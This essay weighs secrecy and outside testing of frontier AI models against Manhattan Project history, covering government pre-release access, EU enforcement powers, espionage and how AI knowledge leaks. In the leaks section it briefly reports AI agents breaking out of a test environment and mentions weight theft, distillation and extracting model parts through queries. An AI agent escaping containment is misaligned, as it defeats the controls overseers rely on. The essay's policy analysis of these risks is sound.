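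Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the Institute. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a major model had been withheld from the Institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received the older Mythos 5 around the same time.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to make American systems secure before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official added that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier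 model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. A British official confirmed the request. In public, the British government said it was still working closely with the United States and that these risks "do not stop at national borders".

However, the Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Its director, Henry de Zoete, said so in a letter to a parliamentary committee and acknowledged that the Institute did not have Anthropic's latest model, Mint reported. OpenAI considered Astra dangerous enough for its highest cyber category. American officials may have already finished with Astra, or they may have applied the policy less consistently than the official claimed.

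The official's reason makes some sense. If a new model can find flaws in American government computers, the government benefits from fixing those flaws before more people have the model. But a few British testers add little risk when the company is about to sell the model to the public. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request covered models the two companies launched on 22 September, Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller versions of GPT-6. Once those were on sale, the Institute could at least buy them like any other customer, but it could not buy Mythos 5.1.

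On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the Institute would again test the strongest models before release. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III where ministers had spoken to technology executives. According to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he confirmed that the Institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list all the models, and it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

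After Congress shut Britain out of nuclear work in 1946, full cooperation on weapons took twelve years to return. The exclusion from AI testing ended within weeks because it was based on a request that officials could drop, and they could just as easily make it again.

The British public could learn little about any of this. In January, a member of Parliament asked which companies had given the Institute early access, and Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote in September that it had been waiting since July for the Institute to confirm a meeting.

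The Institute also cannot stop a release. Westminster Brief reports that the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in the Commons that the Institute's testing had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. She also mentioned growing support for compulsory vetting. At present, developers decide whether to let the Institute test their models and what to do about its findings.

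### Legal rights and voluntary promises

The European Commission has a stronger right to test models than the British testers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough to show that the company obeys the law, or to investigate serious risks to the EU. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its ordinary interface or other technical means, and to its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

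The Commission can investigate models, but companies do not need its approval before each release. Its power also applies mainly to models on the European market. Mythos 5.1 was not for sale there at its launch, but Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model, so the Commission could probably examine it under that name. The Commission mostly cannot investigate a model that a company uses only in its own American offices.

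| Arrangement | Legally binding? | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the European market | The Commission and its experts can demand access |
| California's law on frontier AI | Yes | Published safety information and reports to the state, but no right of entry |
| US preview under the June order | No | The US government sees some models before other partners do |
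| UK Institute's agreements | No | Tests before release |
| White House accord | No | An outside auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Only as far as each contract provides | Work inside the company |

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and to say how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. Developers must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law does not require them to give outside evaluators access. New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required an outside audit every year. Even a compulsory audit would differ from the Commission's power, because companies normally choose and pay their own auditors.

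The heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. No court can enforce the accord, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press.

That month Amodei had also promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see far more than a government tester who receives a model a few weeks early, because they can talk to staff and learn how the company uses its models. But OpenAI chose its own evaluators, and it can have confidential material removed from Apollo's reports. Evaluators therefore get the closest access only if the company they are judging consents. The Commission doesn't need a company's consent, but it has to justify each request.

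Anthropic's promises to the US government in June fit neither category well. No law required them, but a legally binding order was in effect while the company negotiated.

### University researchers

European law gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest online platforms. The AI Act gives them no similar right to examine models, so most academics who study the strongest closed models do it as paying customers. Fable 5 costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, twice as much as Opus 4.8, so an experiment with many thousands of long requests soon becomes expensive.

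The safeguards hinder work in the subjects where outside research would be most useful. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Fable 5 at launch refused requests about security, biology and chemistry, and gave worse answers to questions about building advanced AI. Konwinski objected to treating AI researchers this way, and Anthropic stopped doing it secretly. A biologist at an American university might qualify for Mythos 5.1 through the life-sciences programme, but a colleague in Paris could not at launch. People who find a way round the safeguards can report it to Anthropic, without seeing how the safeguards work, through HackerOne, a service that pays or credits people for finding security flaws.

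Nationality could also limit who can use a model inside the United States. If the June order had lasted and Anthropic had found a way to check nationality, an American professor could have used Fable 5 while foreign students in the same laboratory could not.

Academics can study open-weight models as closely as they like, including by retraining them or examining their internals. Those models are good enough for much research on how AI works, but studying them can't show whether a particular closed model is safe, because its developer may have trained it differently and added different classifiers.

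### Security clearance and paying customers

At Los Alamos, only people with a security clearance could enter the site, and the army kept both the methods and the product from everyone else. AI companies, by contrast, make money by selling their product. Anthropic said that the government had recalled a model used by hundreds of millions of people, who didn't need to know anything about its training to use it.

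Civil nuclear power is a closer parallel. A household can buy electricity from a reactor without entering the plant, and the operator may hold information that its customers cannot see. But unlike electricity, which gives customers no way to rebuild the reactor, a model's answers can be used to train an imitation or, if the safeguards fail, to plan an attack. This is why Anthropic's classifiers have to check each request, however trustworthy the customer, whereas the Manhattan Project's background checks concerned the person.

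Restrictions on Mythos are more like a clearance, since Anthropic approves an organisation for a particular kind of work. The June order used a cruder test than either, because it went by nationality. The Commerce Department could in principle have licensed individual foreigners to use Fable 5, but its letter started by excluding all foreigners, including some of the people who had built the model. The wartime army let foreign scientists in after considering who they were and what they could contribute. Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first reactor in 1942, and British scientists later worked at Los Alamos.

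Companies and governments can also revoke access to a model, whereas the army could not take back what a physicist had learned at Los Alamos. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours, although they kept any answers they had saved. Revoking access works only while the weights stay on computers the company controls, so it would not stop someone who had stolen a copy.

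## How long secrets lasted and what they bought

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a near copy in August 1949. Spies made the copying possible, but nuclear knowledge also got out in other ways. A closed field can leak by four routes:

- *Spying*, when an insider passes information out or an outsider steals it.
- *Independent rediscovery*, when other people work out the same thing for themselves.
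- *Movement of people*, when someone who knows the work takes that knowledge to another employer or country.
- *Inference*, when outsiders draw conclusions from a sudden silence, or from news that something has worked.

Locks and background checks help mainly against spies. They can't stop a foreign physicist from working out the same result independently, and outsiders can notice when a government imposes silence.

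### What the Soviet spies delivered

The first big leak came from London. In July 1941 the MAUD committee, a group of British physicists, reported that a uranium bomb was feasible. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed a summary to Soviet intelligence that September or October. Ord notes that the Soviets may have had the summary slightly before American scientists saw the British results.

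The Soviets did nothing with the report for about a year. David Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, gives two reasons in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and intelligence, thought the material was suspiciously good. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the Soviet project, first saw the report in the autumn of 1942 and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

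Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who worked in the British programme and then at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb in October 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, had independently described the design, which made it less likely that the Americans had planted a false one. In 1951 a congressional committee judged Fuchs by far the most damaging of the spies, according to Time's *SPIES*. The spies delivered about 10,000 typewritten pages in total, by one Soviet estimate.

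The secrets varied widely in how long they lasted.

| Secret | When the Allies had it | When spies gave it to the Soviets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uranium bomb is feasible | July 1941 | September or October 1941 | Two or three months |
| A reactor can run on natural uranium | Probable by February 1940 | March 1943 | About three years |
| A reactor can make plutonium for a bomb | May 1940 in theory, 1941 by experiment | March 1943 | Two to three years |
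| Detailed design of the plutonium bomb | Tested July 1945 | October 1945 | Three months |

The two secrets that lasted longest were in papers that Szilard and Louis Turner withheld in 1940. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which the uranium and the moderator were evenly mixed, and had calculated that these would need enriched uranium, which nobody could yet make in quantity. Szilard's paper would probably have corrected this mistake. When spies reported in 1943 that the Allies were building reactors with natural uranium, the Soviets reconsidered and almost at once found an arrangement that would work with it.

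The physicists' voluntary secrecy seems to have kept something useful from the Soviet Union for three years, though the physicists were worried about Germany. It probably delayed the Soviets little, because the German invasion stopped most Soviet nuclear work in June 1941 anyway.

### How much time the spies saved

Historians disagree about how much sooner the Soviets got the bomb because of their spies. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway wrote that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union would have built one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American design. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) described his view more loosely, saying the spies saved months or even years. Richard Rhodes, whose histories of the bomb Ord relies on, estimated that they saved two years. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), doubted that they saved any time.

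| Historian | Time saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Holloway | Two to three years | The strength of Soviet physics and engineering in the 1940s |
| Rhodes | Two years | The Soviets learned of the plutonium route in March 1943, and would otherwise have learned of it in August 1945 |
| Gordin | Possibly none, but much less uncertainty | The Soviets had to check everything the spies sent |

All of these are counterfactual judgements. Rhodes's has the most definite basis, a date, but it may overstate the time saved. In 1943 the Soviet project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, and in May 1945 its leaders were asking for only another 400 people. A small wartime laboratory can prepare for a crash programme but can't carry it out, so learning of plutonium 29 months early need not have saved even 24 months.

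Gordin is right that checking took effort. Kurchatov was not allowed to tell most of his scientists where the information came from, and many of them thought another Soviet group was working on the same problems. But checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one. Kurchatov wrote to a Party official that espionage had let the Soviets skip many laborious stages of the work. Ord gives one to two years as the common estimate of the time saved, which seems reasonable.

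Espionage also gave the Soviet leaders confidence that the design would work. Without it, they might have spent years on an approach that failed, and the average time saved doesn't show how much that reassurance mattered to them.

The American monopoly would have ended within a few years even if security against spies had been perfect. If Holloway's estimate is right, it would have lasted six or seven years instead of four.

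### Discoveries made twice

Soviet physicists reached some of the secret results without spies. Lev Landau thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1934, a year after Szilard. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a uranium bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, nearly the same figure the MAUD committee reached that year. Holloway says the two men started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, had published in a Cambridge journal. Peierls later said he had wondered whether to publish it.

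Other ideas were much harder to find. A uranium bomb depends on the fast neutrons that fission releases, because a reaction using slowed neutrons would blow the uranium apart too early. British and Soviet physicists realised this. The Americans missed it for two years until the British told them, and the Germans apparently never considered it. It would have been hard in 1940 to judge which ideas were obvious enough to publish, since the Americans, who had the most physicists, had missed one of the simplest.

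Public-key cryptography is a cleaner test of rediscovery, because inventing it required no industrial plant or scarce material. It lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a different key private to unlock it.

James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed by 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a related one in 1974. GCHQ kept all this secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in the United States, with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks.

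GCHQ did not acknowledge its work until 1997. It had kept Cocks's discovery secret for 24 years, but academics found the method independently after about four. They got the credit, and companies built products on their version.

This case shows that good security can't guarantee a long lead in a subject where talented people need little more than paper. Algorithmic research in AI is somewhat like this, although testing an idea at full scale takes a great deal of compute. The case doesn't show how often rediscovery happens. Historians know of it because someone outside found the same thing, and a secret that nobody rediscovered might still be hidden from them.

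### People who moved

In May 1945 the Soviet Union sent physicists to Germany to find out what was left of the German uranium project. Most of the leading German scientists had already moved west to avoid the Soviets, but about 200 specialists ended up working in the Soviet Union, mainly on uranium enrichment and related problems. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, had run the production of uranium metal for the German project. He became a key figure in the plant that made the metal for the Soviet reactors, and in 1949 he received the highest Soviet civilian honour.

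In the 1970s, the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took home designs and knowledge from his work in the Dutch uranium-enrichment industry, and he became one of the central figures in Pakistan's bomb programme. Security in the Dutch industry was fairly loose because the Netherlands had no nuclear weapons programme to protect. Taking the designs made Khan a spy as well as a migrant, but the two are hard to separate when someone carries both documents and experience.

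### Silence and success

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, drew the most famous conclusion from a lack of published research. In 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals for new work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years. He concluded that all three must be working on a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin that the Soviet Union needed its own programme.

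The library's account exaggerates the silence, since Ord notes that Germans published their discovery of neptunium in 1942. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, which seems too early because American physicists only stopped publishing that summer, and a gap in publications takes time to notice.

Flerov was right about the Americans and the British, but he may not have changed anything. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin saw his letter. Soviet intelligence had known about the British work since the previous autumn, and Holloway attributes Stalin's September 1942 order for a small project to intelligence about German research. Still, Flerov had reached the same conclusion without seeing any of those reports, so Breit's system of withholding papers hid the results of the research but not the fact that it was under way.

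Hiroshima was a more important disclosure because it removed most of the doubt about whether a bomb would work and what it would cost. Before August 1945, no government outside the wartime alliance could be sure of either. Ord compares a government in that position to a bidder in an auction where even the losers pay. If it spends too little, it loses the money and gets no weapon, so it is tempted to spend hardly anything. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb a crash programme.

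Once the United States used the bomb, no security system could have kept its feasibility secret. Readers could also learn from deletions. The first printing of the Smyth Report mentioned a problem with reactors that the second left out, and the Soviets compared the two and realised that the problem was important.

### Why knowledge was not enough

By the end of 1945 the Soviets knew nearly everything they needed about the American bomb, but they took almost four more years to test their own because they were short of fissile material. Ord's figures for the Manhattan Project show how much harder it was to obtain the material than the design.

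| Part of the project | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mostly for separating uranium-235 | 60% |
| Hanford, for making plutonium | 20% |
| Los Alamos, for designing the bombs | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Everything else | 12% |

Stealing the design saved the Soviets only the inexpensive part of building the bomb. Ord warns, though, that cost understates the difficulty of the scientific work, because good physicists were nearly impossible to replace even though their salaries were low.

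In August 1945 the Soviets did not know where they would get their uranium. The United States had ore from the Belgian Congo, and in December General Groves claimed that the US and its allies controlled about 90% of the world's supply. Soviet teams had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which, according to Kurchatov, saved a year in building their first experimental reactor. By that estimate, the oxide saved about as much time as the lower estimates for all the espionage. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in eastern Germany, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet atomic project, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

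A top-secret Western assessment from the time, reproduced by History Commons, considered what the Soviets could gain from knowing about French nuclear research. It concluded that this knowledge would not appreciably help with their main limitations, which were a shortage of uranium and the difficulty of building large plants.

Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947. The first plutonium reactor then had to shut down for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The first Soviet bomb came early enough to alarm Washington, but it was about two years behind the Soviet schedule. Once the plants were running, the gap with the United States narrowed. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviets tested a partial one in 1953 and a true one in 1955.

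Another possible obstacle was tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of the bomb's spread and the recollections of its designers to argue that such knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. They concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. A later generation with all the documents would still have to reinvent part of the craft. In a newspaper article that year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (Mackenzie and Spinardi, 1995), they gave general readers this argument as a reason to doubt that the bomb must be with us for ever.

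The slowness of later programmes fits this view. The Soviets had detailed documents, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, yet each took longer than the three years of the Manhattan Project. But a shortage of fissile material would also have slowed them. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists enriched uranium or plutonium first among the things a would-be nuclear state needs, ahead of any specialists. The two explanations overlap, because running a reactor or an enrichment plant is itself a craft.

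An American experiment seems at first to contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi. In the mid-1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested whether a country with no access to secrets could design a bomb. It called the test the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory recruited three physicists with recent doctorates, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and let them use only unclassified information. After about three years, they had a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible.

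The experiment suggests that secrecy about the basic design could delay a competent group by a few years at most. But its limits were considerable:

- The physicists produced a design on paper. They never had to obtain fissile material, shape it or assemble anything.
- They had Livermore's computers, and when they wanted the result of an experiment, they could describe it and let the laboratory's experts tell them what would have happened.
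- They knew that a bomb was possible, which nobody had known for certain in 1940.
- The laboratory ran the experiment once, with three people.

MacKenzie and Spinardi focused mostly on the skills the experiment left out. Their argument is compatible with the experiment's result if physicists can work out a crude design from books but need practice and material to build a reliable weapon. In that case, a country may overestimate the harm from a stolen design and underestimate the harm from losing experienced people.

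### How AI leaks

Knowledge about AI escapes by the same routes, often faster.

Spies and thieves can take methods or weights. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI hardware and systems while secretly working with two Chinese companies. Weights have also leaked. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta had meant to release them fairly widely anyway, so the incident is weak evidence of how secure a well-guarded model would be, but it shows how quickly a copy can spread.

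AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes five levels of protection for model weights, developed by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute. The lowest would stop amateur hackers. The highest is meant to stop the best national espionage agencies, which may assign more than a thousand specialists to one target for years. These agencies might recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, or measure a building's power use and radio emissions. The list now looks incomplete because a company also has to consider AI agents already running on its own computers as possible attackers. OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

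Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that most laboratory staff don't need to read a frontier model's full weights, so the strictest rules could apply to small groups. The weights can also fill a terabyte or more, which gives a company a chance to notice or slow down a transfer. A valuable training method is harder to protect because it may fit in a short message.

Los Alamos-style screening would be harder to introduce. By one measure, nearly half of the best AI researchers are originally from China. Investigators would need months or years to clear many of them, and a company that excluded them would lose far more honest researchers than spies. The Manhattan Project faced a similar choice with refugees and accepted the risk, admitting Enrico Fermi but also Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union.

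Atomic spies mostly acted from political conviction. Ord suggests that a belief in open technology might similarly motivate people to leak AI secrets. Money is probably a stronger motive in a private company than it was at Los Alamos, because an engineer who takes a secret to a competitor usually risks a lawsuit, while an atomic spy risked execution.

Reasoning models show how fast rivals can reproduce an advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not explain the training method in detail and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published its weights and a paper on the method. The news that the approach worked gave DeepSeek part of what it needed, as the news of Hiroshima had done for rivals of the United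 States.

OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had trained R1 on o1's answers, which DeepSeek denied. If OpenAI was right, R1 was partly an imitation of o1. Training on a rival's outputs, called distillation, has no good nuclear counterpart. Scientists could learn something about a foreign bomb by collecting its fallout, but there were few explosions to study. An AI company that wants customers has to give out millions of answers, and each one carries a little information about the model. AI Frontiers also reports that researchers recovered entire chunks of one OpenAI model by sending it queries. In the best-known published case, researchers recovered one layer, a small fraction of the model.

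Nevo contrasts this with cryptography, where decades of trial and error have shown that people can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. Nobody has comparable assurance about an AI model. Companies can limit how many questions a customer asks and ban suspicious accounts, but a determined copier can open more accounts.

Leaks through people who change jobs are the hardest to stop by lawful means. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI and other rivals, and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new laboratory. California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Departing researchers may not take documents, but they still know which experiments failed. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's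 point that documents and files cannot transfer tacit knowledge effectively, so a company that wants a rival's skills has to hire its people.

### Stolen weights and scarce chips

Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model, and the atomic spies never obtained anything comparable. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, gave the Soviets 162 millionths of a gram of uranium-235, when a bomb needed kilograms. The equivalent theft would have been a finished bomb, but that would have given the Soviets only one, while a stolen model can run on as many machines as the thief can supply.

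Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Holding a terabyte of weights in memory takes at least 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each, and answering many users at once takes many more. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, so a shortage that would stop a newcomer from training one would do little to stop a thief from running a few copies.

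Several of the works that Hatz reviewed nevertheless treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material. In one of them, Cullen O'Keefe proposes "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that did not join. The comparison is useful because chips and fissile material are both physical and hard to produce, but they differ in ways that matter for such a plan.

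| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum useful amount | A definite quantity, below which there is no bomb | None; with fewer chips, work is slower or models are smaller |
| After use | A bomb consumes it | A chip works for years, until better ones displace it |
| Use from a distance | Impossible | Common, since cloud companies rent out computing |
| Effect of better methods | Less material per bomb, within physical limits | Much less computing for the same result, year after year |
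| Ordinary uses | Few outside reactors and research | Many across the economy |

Most of these differences make controlling chips less effective than controlling plutonium. A country denied supplies may also find its own, as the Soviets did with uranium. Groves thought he could keep them short of ore because he believed it was scarce, but it turned out to be fairly common once people searched hard for it. Countries that cannot buy the best chips likewise have a strong reason to make their own. That may take longer than it took the Soviets to find uranium, because making advanced chips requires the kind of skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi described, spread across many specialised suppliers.

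### Four years and four months

Ord uses the Soviet case to argue that AI companies have to work on safety and control while they build more powerful systems. Some people have suggested leaving this work until just before the systems become dangerous, which would require the leading company to have time to spare. Ord argues that even if a company raised its security to the level of Los Alamos, key ideas would leak within roughly two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, and the leader would have almost no time to stop and work on safety.

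He considers the objection that only the Soviets spied so successfully, because communist sympathisers in Western universities helped them. He grants that the objection has some merit, but guesses that spying will remain very effective.

Ord's evidence that ideas leak is strong. Nuclear history gives less support to his next step, that leaked ideas keep a rival close behind, because the Soviets had the bomb design within months and were still four years behind. Fissile material gave the Americans a lead that secrecy could not have. Ord's conclusion holds better for AI if a rival can turn an idea into a product more quickly, and the recent record suggests that it can.

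Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. To see what four months is worth, one can combine the lag with a measure of progress. METR measures a model by the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that it completes half the time. If that length doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's tasks longer by a factor of

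2^(*L*/*d*)

Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both put the doubling time at about four months in 2026, though the Institute's figure was for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. With *L* and *d* both at four, the lead is worth one doubling. If the best closed model completes half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, the best open one does equally well on tasks that take 6. Other assumptions change the answer, but not enormously:

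| Lead | Doubling time | Leader's tasks are longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 |
| 4 months | 3 months, close to METR's figure for the period since 2024 | 2.5 |
| 4 months | 7 months, METR's figure for 2019 to 2025 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 4 months | 3.4 |

The last row is included because Epoch compares open models with models that companies have released. A company may use a better model internally for months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with the one that produced its mathematical proofs. If the leading company holds a model back for three months, a measured lag of four months is actually a lag of seven.

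The estimate has other weaknesses. Epoch's lag comes from a general index of test scores, while the doubling times come mainly from software tasks. Open models may also do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar work. And the lag reflects more than secrecy, because open-weight developers usually have fewer chips than the leading American companies and would be behind even if everyone published everything.

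The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon 49 months after the United States did, a gap about twelve times as long as the open-weight lag. Converting that ratio into twelve doublings would be a mistake because, as Horowitz and Kahn pointed out, a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while a slightly weaker AI model is still useful.

A short lead can still give software owners time to fix flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them. It is far less useful for a research problem that may take years, which is the case Ord had in mind. If someone steals the weights on the day training ends, the company loses even its four-month lead over them.

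## What closed work does to error-checking and to the scientists' say

The argument for closure works only if the time gained through secrecy outweighs the harm it does. Critics usually say that mistakes last longer when few people can look for them, and that scientists lose their say once the work belongs to an institution. Most of the evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, and some of its best-known stories prove less than people think.

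### Ten readers or a hundred

A secret result reaches mostly the author's colleagues, while a published one also reaches people with different equipment and assumptions, who may badly want it to be wrong. Suppose each reader independently has a 5% chance of noticing an error. Ten readers will all miss it about 60% of the time, and a hundred less than 1% of the time. Compartmentalisation also lowers each reader's chance, because someone who doesn't know what a number is for can't easily see that it is wrong. If the chance falls to 1%, ten readers will all miss the error about 90% of the time.

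These figures are invented, and they overstate how well open science catches errors. Physicists with the same training overlook the same things, and few papers get a hundred careful readers. Secret programmes correct errors too, as when Wilhelm Hanle found the boron in German graphite a few months after Walther Bothe had missed it.

Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos during the war, gave a clear example of the harm in a 1975 talk. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving large containers of uranium solution with no special care. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and expected never to have that much in one place. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons. In solution, less than a kilogram of uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, whereas a bare metal sphere needs about 50 kilograms. The danger would have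 grown as Oak Ridge produced more uranium-235.

Radiation from a chain reaction in a tank at Oak Ridge could have killed people nearby. Feynman spoke of an explosion, but the tank would not have gone off like a bomb. Oppenheimer sent him to warn that Los Alamos would not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there knew how the process worked. The army gave way, and once the engineers understood the hazard, they changed the plant. Feynman was an entertainer telling a thirty-year-old story, but it fits what historians know about how little Oak Ridge workers were allowed to learn.

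Feynman also described how secrecy slowed the work. The army had assigned young recruits to run calculating machines at Los Alamos without telling them what the numbers meant, and they solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the project, they solved nine in three months. He had also taken over the group and found a way to run several problems at once, so telling the recruits about the project can't account for all of the ninefold improvement.

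Leo Szilard blamed compartmentalisation for a far larger delay. After the war he told Congress that the Americans could have realised about eighteen months sooner that they could make enough uranium-235 for bombs. He said nobody had put the relevant facts together because they were held in different compartments. The Americans overlooked the importance of fast neutrons for a long time, but the British physicists who understood it were also working in secret. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls set out the case for a uranium-235 bomb in March 1940, and the British committee that took up their idea initially excluded them because they were foreign-born. Secrecy therefore can't fully explain why the Americans were slower. Szilard was also a hostile witness, since General Groves distrusted him and had agents follow him.

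The criticality accidents at Los Alamos, in which a chain reaction started unintentionally, are harder to blame on secrecy.

| Date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June 1945 | Water leaked into an assembly of enriched uranium | Three people received radiation, none seriously |
| 21 August 1945 | Harry Daghlian dropped a neutron-reflecting brick on a plutonium core | He died 25 days later |
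| 21 May 1946 | Louis Slotin's screwdriver slipped as he held a beryllium shell partly open over the same core | He died nine days later |

The June accident involved the same effect of water on neutrons that had worried Segrè at Oak Ridge, and it happened at the laboratory that best understood that effect. Daghlian and Slotin both knew what could go wrong. Daghlian broke the safety rules by experimenting alone at night, and colleagues had warned Slotin about his method. An outside inspector might have ended such manual experiments after Daghlian's death, but Los Alamos switched to remote control only after Slotin also died.

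### Open discussion inside the fence

Los Alamos is also the best evidence that closed research can correct itself. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let the scientists discuss their work across divisions, and they held a regular colloquium on the laboratory's main problems. When Segrè's group found in 1944 that reactor plutonium would ruin the planned bomb design, the whole laboratory changed course within weeks. This was possible because people in other divisions knew enough to understand the problem and help with an alternative.

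At Hanford, a different safeguard against error came from engineers at the chemical company DuPont, who were wary of the physicists' calculations. They built the first large reactor with room for about a third more fuel channels than the physicists wanted. In September 1944 the chain reaction died out hours after the reactor started, because a fission product was absorbing neutrons. The operators overcame this by loading fuel into the extra channels. The engineers were part of the project, but they had a separate employer and thought differently from the physicists.

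Closed research can find its errors if it includes enough competent people who are free to disagree. Groves could bring a large share of the world's best physicists into one closed project, but no AI company can do the same with AI researchers. The Manhattan Project's success shows only that errors did not stop it from making a bomb. It is weak evidence about errors that would have harmed workers or neighbours without delaying the work, which are closer to what worries people about AI.

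### What outsiders can check about AI

Anyone who buys access to a released model can test whether it refuses a particular request, and anyone with the text of one of OpenAI's mathematical proofs can look for a mistake. But checking a claim about how a company's own agents behaved, or how well it supervises them, requires records that only the company has.

Outsiders also can't correct a result that a company never publishes. In December 2025 Wired, citing four unnamed sources, reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had resigned because the company had become reluctant to publish unfavourable findings (as relayed in Landymore, *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*). One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team was turning into OpenAI's propaganda arm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, replied that the company should build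 solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. Readers who check the figures in OpenAI's economic papers still can't tell whether the company withheld a less favourable study.

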